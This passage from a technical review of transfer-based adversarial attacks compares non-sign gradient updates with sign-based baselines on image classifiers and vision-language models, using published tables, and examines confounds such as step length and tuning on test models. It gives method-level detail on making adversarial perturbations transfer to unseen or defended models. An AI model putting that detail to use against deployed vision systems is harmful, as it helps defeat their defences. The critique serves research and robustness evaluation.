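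How far the attacker should move the large entries differs consistently between the two kinds of target. Han and colleagues varied the factor c, which caps each entry's movement at cα per step, in their attack combined with momentum, DI, TI and SI. Although they mention sampling in their description, the success rates fit the version without it. The table shows averages over four source models.

| Update | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
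|---|---|---|
| Sign | 81.9 | 65.6 |
| Staircase | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| Logarithmic, c = 2 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| Logarithmic, c = 3 | 85.3 | 64.8 |
| Logarithmic, c = 4 | 85.8 | 60.8 |
| Logarithmic, c = 5 | 85.8 | 57.6 |

Raising c from 2 to 4 gains 1.4 points on normally trained targets but loses 8.1 on adversarially trained ones. At c = 3, the attack is slightly worse than the sign update on adversarially trained targets. At c = 2, the logarithmic update and the staircase perform nearly equally, so the exact shape of the rule matters less than the size of the steps.

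Cheng and colleagues found something similar, since the larger K they use for adversarially trained targets gives a smaller multiplier. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't choose K this way. Cheng and colleagues also picked both values of K by measuring transfer from Inception-v3 to the same target networks that appear in their results, which favours FGNM_K somewhat over the sign. FGNM_N has no K to choose. On adversarially trained targets it does about as well as FGNM_K, and with MI-FGSM it does slightly better, gaining 3.3 points over the sign.

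Papers use "adversarially trained" to describe different kinds of networks. The three targets in these tests were trained on adversarial examples transferred from other networks, a method called ensemble adversarial training. Yang and colleagues used targets from a public collection of networks built to resist white-box attacks, and these are much harder to fool.

### RGD and raw gradients

Yang and colleagues tested how well RGD, which accumulates raw gradients in an unclipped hidden variable, transfers to other models. They generated all their adversarial examples with ten-step attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50. The table shows success rates on ImageNet at two perturbation limits.

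| Target | ε | PGD | Raw PGD | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8/255 | 54.52 | 24.34 | 59.42 |
| VGG19-BN | 8/255 | 51.06 | 26.51 | 59.40 |
| Inception-v3 | 8/255 | 29.04 | 22.42 | 34.82 |
| Robust PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 30.88 |
| Robust WideResNet-50 | 8/255 | 12.13 | 12.55 | 12.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 16/255 | 77.58 | 42.76 | 81.10 |
| Inception-v3 | 16/255 | 44.04 | 35.01 | 54.60 |
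| Robust PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | 34.00 | 37.66 | 38.22 |
| Robust WideResNet-50 | 16/255 | 15.03 | 19.12 | 19.62 |

At ε = 8/255, RGD gains 5 to 8 points on the normally trained targets but less than 1 point on the robust ones. The gains on robust targets are larger than the variation over five runs, so they are probably real, but they are too small to matter much in practice. At 16/255, the gains on robust targets are 4 to 6 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RGD gains 13 to 14 points on normally trained targets and 0.9 to 1.5 on robust ones.

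On robust ImageNet targets at 16/255, raw PGD achieves most of RGD's gain, so the gain seems to come mostly from removing the sign. On normally trained targets, raw PGD does far worse than sign PGD, by 30 points on DenseNet-121 at 8/255, so RGD's advantage there depends on the hidden variable.

Yang and colleagues did not compare RGD with a momentum attack that keeps the sign, either in these transfer tests or in their white-box tests. Cheng and colleagues found that adding momentum to I-FGSM raised average success on normally trained targets by 29 points, far more than RGD adds to PGD here. The two gains are not directly comparable, since the PGD baseline has a tuned step size, but the gap makes it quite possible that momentum would match or beat RGD.

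Raw PGD transfers poorly, yet FGNM_N, which also steps along the raw gradient and clips every time, improves on I-FGSM by ten points. This is probably because FGNM_N rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every iteration, while raw PGD uses one multiplier for all images and iterations. A normally trained network often assigns the true class such a high probability that its gradient is tiny at first, so a multiplier that works for one image may barely change another. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raw PGD fooled even the source model on only 79% of images, compared with 99% for sign PGD.

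### Images that the target already gets wrong

A success rate can include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all five of their networks classify correctly. It is unclear from the later papers whether every target classified all the test images correctly before the attack.

The published figures suggest that papers differed in whether they counted clean errors, meaning images misclassified before the attack. With Inception-v3 as the source and I-FGSM as the attack, Cheng and colleagues report success rates of 12.1%, 12.6% and 4.6% on three adversarially trained networks, and Zhang and colleagues report 12.1%, 12.1% and 4.9%. Han and colleagues report 5.0%, 5.2% and 2.1% with the same ε, step size and number of iterations. Counting clean errors in the first two papers but not the third could produce such a gap.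 However, the gap is just as large on Inception-v4, at 29.4% against 21.7%, so different image sets or software probably contribute.

The evidence that success rates include clean errors, meaning images the model misclassifies without an attack, is stronger for RGD's robust targets. Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 raises PGD's success on the robust PreActResNet-18 only from 30.1% to 34.0%. If success rose linearly with ε, it would be about 26% without an attack. On that rough estimate, PGD's perturbation at 8/255 fools the model on only about 4% of the images, and RGD's extra 0.8 points is a fifth of that. RGD's advantage would then be small in absolute terms, but larger relative to PGD's effect than the raw rates of 30.09% and 30.88% suggest.

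The target's errors on clean images hardly affect gains measured in percentage points. If the target misclassifies the same 8% of images with or without the attack, a true gain of 10 points appears as 9.2. But these errors can badly distort ratios, so a claim that an update doubles the success rate on a resistant target needs care. They have almost no effect in targeted attacks, because the target is very unlikely to classify a clean image as the class the attacker chose. For example, the sign version of I-FGSM had a targeted success rate of 0.0% on a held-out ResNet-152.

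### The gains side by side

The table below collects comparable results from the four papers that give detailed figures. Success rates and gains are in percentage points, and ε is in brightness levels. "Combined" means momentum, DI, TI and SI together.

| Update | Source | Target | ε | Baseline | Baseline success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGNM_K | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 16 | I-FGSM | 29.4 | +19.3 |
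| FGNM_K | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 16 | MI-FGSM | 55.1 | +3.9 |
| FGNM_K | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 16 | MI-FGSM | 22.2 | −0.3 |
| Staircase | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 16 | I-FGSM | 30.0 | +10.6 |
| Staircase | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 16 | MI-FGSM | 55.7 | +1.8 |
| Staircase | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 16 | MI-FGSM | 21.9 | +0.8 |
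| Logarithmic, c = 2 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 16 | I-FGSM | 21.7 | +9.7 |
| Logarithmic, c = 2 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 16 | Combined | 83.3 | +2.9 |
| Logarithmic, c = 2 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 16 | Combined | 64.7 | +2.8 |
| RGD | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 8 | PGD | 54.5 | +4.9 |
| RGD | ResNet-50 | PreActResNet-18, robust | 8 | PGD | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| FGNM_K, targeted | Three networks | Fourth network | 16 | DI | 10.5 | +19.1 |
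| Staircase, targeted | Three networks | Fourth network | 16 | DI | 10.5 | +10.9 |
| Staircase, targeted | Three networks | Fourth network | 16 | MI-FGSM | 3.6 | +0.2 |

The summary figures in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* are harder to use than its detailed results. The abstract gives an average gain of 9.5 points for untargeted transfer, while the introduction gives 11.3 for normally trained targets and 7.0 for defended ones. These figures are compatible if the abstract pools both groups, because the average weighted by their 16 and 12 source-target pairs is 9.5. For targeted attacks on defended models, the abstract's maximum gain of 15.1 points and average gain of 12.7 are for white-box attacks. The maximum and average gains in transfer are 18.5 and 8.3 points.

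Some averages in the paper's discussion of adversarially trained targets are also too high. It gives average gains of 12.0, 17.2, 13.3 and 26.4 points for the best versions with I-FGSM, DI, TI and SI, but the detailed results average 9.0, 12.9, 10.0 and 19.8. Adding up twelve gains and dividing by nine instead of twelve gives roughly the higher figures.

Almost all the targets in these papers are convolutional networks designed between about 2015 and 2018, and many belong to the Inception family. The robust networks that Yang and colleagues attacked were trained around 2019 and 2020, but they are also convolutional. Yang and colleagues used a vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another, in their white-box tests but not as a transfer target.

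## What else could explain the reported gains

Replacing the sign usually changes something else too. Some of the new updates take longer steps than the sign attack they are compared with, and some have an extra setting to tune. One uses a sampling method that computes thirteen gradients where the sign attack computes one. Any of these differences could improve transfer even if gradient magnitudes carried no information about the target.

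### Longer steps

The largest gains in untargeted transfer come from FGNM_K, the ranked multiplier in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*. The sign attack uses a step size of α = ε/T, or 1.6 levels. At K = 120,000, FGNM_K moves 55% of entries by more than α before clipping. In attacks on Inception-v3 without momentum, the average FGNM_K perturbation is 1.7 times as long as the I-FGSM one.

Such short steps make I-FGSM a weak baseline. Tao and colleagues used it to craft adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v3, varying the number of iterations. Success peaked at 37.1% with two iterations and fell to 15.5% with twenty. Because α = ε/T, each step is 8 levels with two iterations and 0.8 with twenty. If signs changed at random between iterations, the root mean square change per entry would be 11.3 levels after two iterations and 3.6 after twenty. Tao and colleagues attribute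 the drop in success to step sizes that never shrink, but smaller perturbations could also explain it.

I-FGSM succeeds 18.5% of the time on this pair with the usual ten iterations. Cutting the iterations to two raises the success rate by 18.6 points while keeping the sign operation, about as much as FGNM_K gains over I-FGSM on average in its own tests. This is only one pair of models, and the number of iterations changes along with α.

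More evidence comes from the TransferAttack benchmark in *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It runs many transfer attacks under the same settings, with ResNet-50 as the source, ε = 16/255 and ten iterations for the iterated attacks. The next table averages its results for five attacks without momentum. The targets are three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network, and the others denoise, purify or randomise the input.

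| Attack | Change from I-FGSM | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| Staircase | Weights by rank | 37.2 | 15.8 | 26.6 |
| FGSM | One sign step of 16 levels | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| VA-I-FGSM | Longer sign steps, extra gradients from other classes | 42.1 | 13.8 | 27.7 |
| PI | Longer sign steps, excess moved to nearby pixels | 64.0 | 19.8 | 42.2 |

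FGSM fools the source model only 49.2% of the time, yet it transfers to convolutional networks better than the staircase, and PI does better still. PI and VA-I-FGSM change more than the step length, so their results don't measure the effect of step length exactly. But they show that a sign attack that doesn't use gradient magnitudes can gain more than the staircase.

Step length probably doesn't explain all of the gain. FGNM_N, which keeps each step at the Euclidean length of a sign step, achieves about half of FGNM_K's gain over I-FGSM on normally trained targets and nearly all of it on adversarially trained ones. But FGNM_N moves the largest entries further than α, so a sign attack with a larger α might match its results.

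A fair test would tune α as carefully for the sign attack as for the non-sign attack, using images and target models that are not in the results. Both attacks would use the same momentum, perturbation limit and number of gradient computations. A further control would keep the non-sign attack's signs and step sizes but shuffle the sizes randomly among the entries. If the shuffled attack transferred as well as the original, the benefit would come from uneven steps rather than from the gradient's magnitudes.

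No published test of these updates appears to meet all these conditions. Cheng and colleagues, Han and colleagues and the benchmark all keep α at 1.6 levels for I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size of PGD and found that RGD still transferred better to normally trained networks, but their sign attack had no momentum.

### Settings chosen on the test models

Cheng and colleagues chose K based on how well the resulting attack transferred to the same networks they report results on. They tried 537 values of K, while the sign attack had only one setting.

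Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success, but the effect here is probably small. Cheng and colleagues chose K using only Inception-v3 as the source, so if K fitted that source by chance, the gain should shrink with other sources. Without momentum, FGNM_K gains 18 points on normally trained targets from Inception-v3 and an average of 19 from the other three sources. With momentum, it gains 4 points from Inception-v3 and an average of 3 from the others. They also used one K for all attacks against a given kind of target, which left less room to fit K to each attack. FGNM_K benefited more because the search for K tuned its step length but not that of the attack it was compared with.

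In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han and colleagues similarly chose the rescale factor c, the number of samples and the sampling range by measuring transfer from Inception-v3 to six networks that appear in their main results. Yuan and colleagues were more careful with the fixed multiplier γ, which they tuned on separate images.

### Thirteen gradients instead of one

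The full method of Han and colleagues raises the success rate of MI-FGSM from 44.3% to 82.0% on transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. It replaces the sign with the logarithmic rescaling, but it also averages gradients over a chain of noisy images, a technique they call depth-first sampling:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^i, y), \qquad x_t^0 = x_t, \quad x_t^{i+1} = x_t^i + \xi_i$$

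The attacker builds a chain of N noisy images, starting from the current image and adding uniform random noise ξ between −βε and βε at each step, so the noise accumulates. With N = 12, β = 1.5 and ε equal to the full budget of 16, a single step can change a pixel by up to 24 levels. After twelve steps, the standard deviation of the noise is 48 levels, three times the budget. The attacker uses the noisy images only to compute gradients, and they never become part of the adversarial example.

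This takes 13 gradient computations per iteration, so a ten-step attack needs 130 instead of ten. Han and colleagues found that transfer improved rapidly as N increased and peaked when N was about 12.

Their main comparison includes no attack that combines momentum, sampling and the sign, so we can't tell from it how much of the 38-point gain comes from sampling and how much from rescaling. Two of their other experiments can separate these effects. The table averages success over four sources, with three targets of each kind per source. "Combined" again means momentum, DI, TI and SI.

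| Attack and targets | Sign | Rescaled | Sign with sampling | Rescaled with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum, normally trained | 23.8 | 32.5 | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| No momentum, adversarially trained | 5.7 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 36.3 |
| Combined, normally trained | 83.4 | 84.4 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Combined, adversarially trained | 67.5 | 68.9 | 84.3 | 86.4 |

Sampling accounts for most of the improvement in every row. In the combined attack from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, adding sampling while keeping the sign raises success from 84.0% to 91.9%, and rescaling adds another 1.4 points.

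The first two rows are better evidence that magnitudes help. When both attacks use sampling, rescaling adds 14 points on normally trained targets and 10 on adversarially trained ones, more than it adds without sampling. Both attacks use the same number of gradients, the same α and the same clipping. For Gaussian entries, the rescaled step is only about 10% longer than a sign step before clipping. However, neither attack uses momentum, and the gain falls to about two points in the combined attack, which does use it.

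That remaining gain is close to the variation between experiments. The 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper both report the combined sign attack with sampling and list the same sampling settings, but the average on normally trained targets is 88.0% in 2022 and 89.0% in 2023, and single pairs differ by up to three points. Both versions report about the same gain from rescaling, which the 2022 version gives as "about 2%".

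The type of sampling also matters. Han and colleagues compared their depth-first sampling with an older method that adds Gaussian noise to the current image for each sample, without forming a chain. They used 12 samples for their own method and 20 for the older one, and kept the sign in both. In the combined attack, the older method averages 83.4% on normally trained targets, the same as no sampling, but reaches 83.5% on adversarially trained ones. Depth-first sampling improves both averages. An attacker who can compute thirteen times as many gradients can therefore gain a lot without replacing the sign, but the result depends on where he computes them.

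### Baselines that differ between papers

I-FGSM examples made on Inception-v3 fool Inception-v4 29.4% of the time in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and 21.7% of the time in Han and colleagues', even though the attack settings match. One difference is that Cheng and colleagues used the 1,000 images from the 2017 attack competition, while Han and colleagues picked 1,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set.

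MI-FGSM results on this pair vary even more, from 44.3% (Han and colleagues) to 55.7% (Zhang and colleagues). These gaps are larger than most of the gains reported for non-sign updates with momentum.

A weak baseline in one paper does not invalidate a comparison within that paper, where both attacks use the same images, but it makes comparisons between papers unreliable. On this pair, I-FGSM reaches 41.9% with FGNM_N and 31.4% with logarithmic rescaling, a gap of 10.5 points, but the sign baseline in the FGNM_N paper is already 7.7 points higher than the one in the logarithmic rescaling paper.

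The order reverses for the combined attack, where the sign version succeeds 77.2% of the time for Cheng and colleagues and at least 83.3% for Han and colleagues. For TI, Cheng and colleagues blur the gradient with a 15 by 15 grid of weights, while Han and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid. The wider blur may weaken transfer to normally trained networks, and in Cheng and colleagues' tests, adding TI to DI and SI lowered the average success rate on these targets by 12 points. Cheng and colleagues also apply DI's random resizing with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5.

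Using the same settings removes most of this variation. Tao and colleagues' experiments and the TransferAttack benchmark both include I-FGSM and MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255 and ten iterations. Their results differ by at most two points on the six target networks they share.

### Independent tests of the sign

The benchmark's comparison of the staircase with I-FGSM is the closest to an independent test of the sign operation. The two attacks differ only in how they weight each entry. The staircase gains 8.0 points on convolutional networks, similar to the 9.1 that Zhang and colleagues reported on their own targets, but only 3.5 on transformers and 2.0 on the defences. Adding momentum to I-FGSM instead gains 20.3, 10.5 and 7.0 points on the same three groups.

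The benchmark does not include the staircase with momentum, any version of FGNM, or RGD, but it includes three other non-sign attacks with momentum, which the next table compares with three sign attacks.

| Attack | How it moves the image | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Sign | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| AI-FGTM | tanh | 45.0 | 21.4 | 30.2 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Adaptive step sizes | 54.3 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
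| VMI-FGSM | Sign, several gradients per step | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | Sign, several gradients per step | 76.9 | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| SMI-FGRM | Logarithmic rescaling with depth-first sampling | 71.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

AI-FGTM does worse than MI-FGSM on all twelve targets. This contradicts the small gain that Zou and colleagues reported, although AI-FGTM's smaller perturbations may still be an advantage. AdaMSI-FGM gains 1.8 points over MI-FGSM on average, but it also changes the momentum, so the gain may not come from removing the sign.

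SMI-FGRM, the full method of Han and colleagues, shows a large gain over MI-FGSM, but VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM are fairer baselines. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images, and EMI-FGSM averages gradients at points along the previous direction. Over all twelve targets, SMI-FGRM averages 50.1%, compared with 48.8% for VMI-FGSM and 50.9% for EMI-FGSM. SMI-FGRM is the best of the three on the defences and the worst on transformers. The benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients, so even this comparison is not exactly equal.

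Wang and colleagues point out that AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM do not beat VMI-FGSM, and take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the field. The criticism is partly misplaced for AI-FGTM, because Zou and colleagues first described it in 2020, before VMI-FGSM appeared in 2021. The benchmark is also not neutral between all the attacks, because Xiaosen Wang helped design VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and PGN, all strong sign attacks in the comparison. But he had no part in the staircase attack or I-FGSM, so this cannot have biased the comparison between those two.

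The most successful attack in the same comparison is MEF, which looks for images in flat regions of high loss. It averages 93.6% on the convolutional networks and 81.6% on transformers. Tao and colleagues class it as a sign-based attack, along with PGN. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* observes that the many attacks derived from MI-FGSM scale their perturbations only with the sign. Attacks that use the sign can therefore transfer well, though these results don't show whether MEF would do better without it.

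Other reviews do not settle what explains the gains. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) benchmarks more than 30 attacks and draws conclusions about which input changes and optimisers work well together and which source and target models to choose. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, the 2025 survey, repeats the criticism of the sign but does not test it. It also prints the wrong formula for RGD. Its version divides the gradient by its largest entry and clips after every step, so it lacks the hidden variable that separated RGD from the much weaker raw PGD.

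There appears to be no independent test that changes only the sign operation in a momentum attack, and none that tunes α for the sign attack.

### Step sizes that never increase

Tao and colleagues applied their rule that an entry's step size must never increase to MI-FGSM. Their version, called MDCS-MI, replaces the sign step with

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right), \quad d_{0,i} = 1, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\, d_t \odot m_{t+1}\}$$

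where m is the momentum, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the clipping is written in simplified form.

The starting value of 1 makes this a non-sign update. In the first step, entries with momentum 3 and 1 both move by α, but an entry with momentum 0.2 moves by only 0.2α. Small entries therefore keep their relative magnitudes, while the movement of large ones is capped. How many entries reach the cap depends on how the attacker scales the gradient. If its absolute values sum to 1, as printed, almost no entry would come near the cap and the image would barely change. The code presumably scales the gradient differently.

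With ResNet-50 as the source model, MDCS-MI beats MI-FGSM by 5.0 to 7.8 points on three convolutional networks, but by only 0.2 to 4.2 points on three transformers. On eight defended or adversarially trained models, it gains an average of 1.3 points, though it does 1.2 points worse than MI-FGSM on one of them.

Step length could again explain the reported gains. Tao and colleagues set α = γε/T and searched for γ between 2 and 4, so an entry can move two to four times as far per step as in MI-FGSM with its standard α.

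The proof by Tao and colleagues also gives limited support. It shows that, for a concave loss, the loss at the average of all the images in the attack approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes that α shrinks as 1/√t, but the experiments keep it constant. They justify concavity on the grounds that the allowed region is small and successful attacks raise the loss, but a loss can rise without being concave. Above all, the result concerns the source model, which I-FGSM already fools on 99.7% of images.

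A benefit measured against MI-FGSM does not necessarily carry over to the strongest attacks. Adding the same rule to MEF raises transfer to the convolutional networks by 1 to 2 points but lowers transfer to the vision transformer ViT-B from 65.3% to 58.7%. Adding it to OPS, an attack that already succeeds on 89% to 98% of images, raises the success rate by about one point.

### Vision-language models

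Tao and colleagues also tested their rule on models that match images with captions. They took three published attacks that use PGD to change the image, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, and replaced the PGD update with their own. They used ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP in turn as the source model. An attack succeeds if the correct match no longer comes first in the search results. They limited the change to the image to 8/255 and ran ten iterations.

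The new update improved transfer in all 72 comparisons, which cover three attacks, twelve pairs of models and two search directions. The average gain was 4.4 points for SGA and 4.1 for both DRA and SA-AET. Gains averaged about 3 points with ALBEF or TCL as the source model and more than 5 with either version of CLIP.

Longer steps are a less likely explanation here. The PGD attacks already used steps of 2 levels, or 2.5 times ε/T. With γ between 2 and 4, the new update would take steps of at most 1.6 to 3.2 levels. The gains are also consistent, which is hard to attribute to chance.

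None of the baselines uses momentum. The new rule stores each gradient entry's largest past value, so it can reduce the effect of later reversals, much as momentum does. Comparing it with a sign-based PGD attack that uses momentum would show how much of the four-point gain remains when both attacks use earlier gradients.
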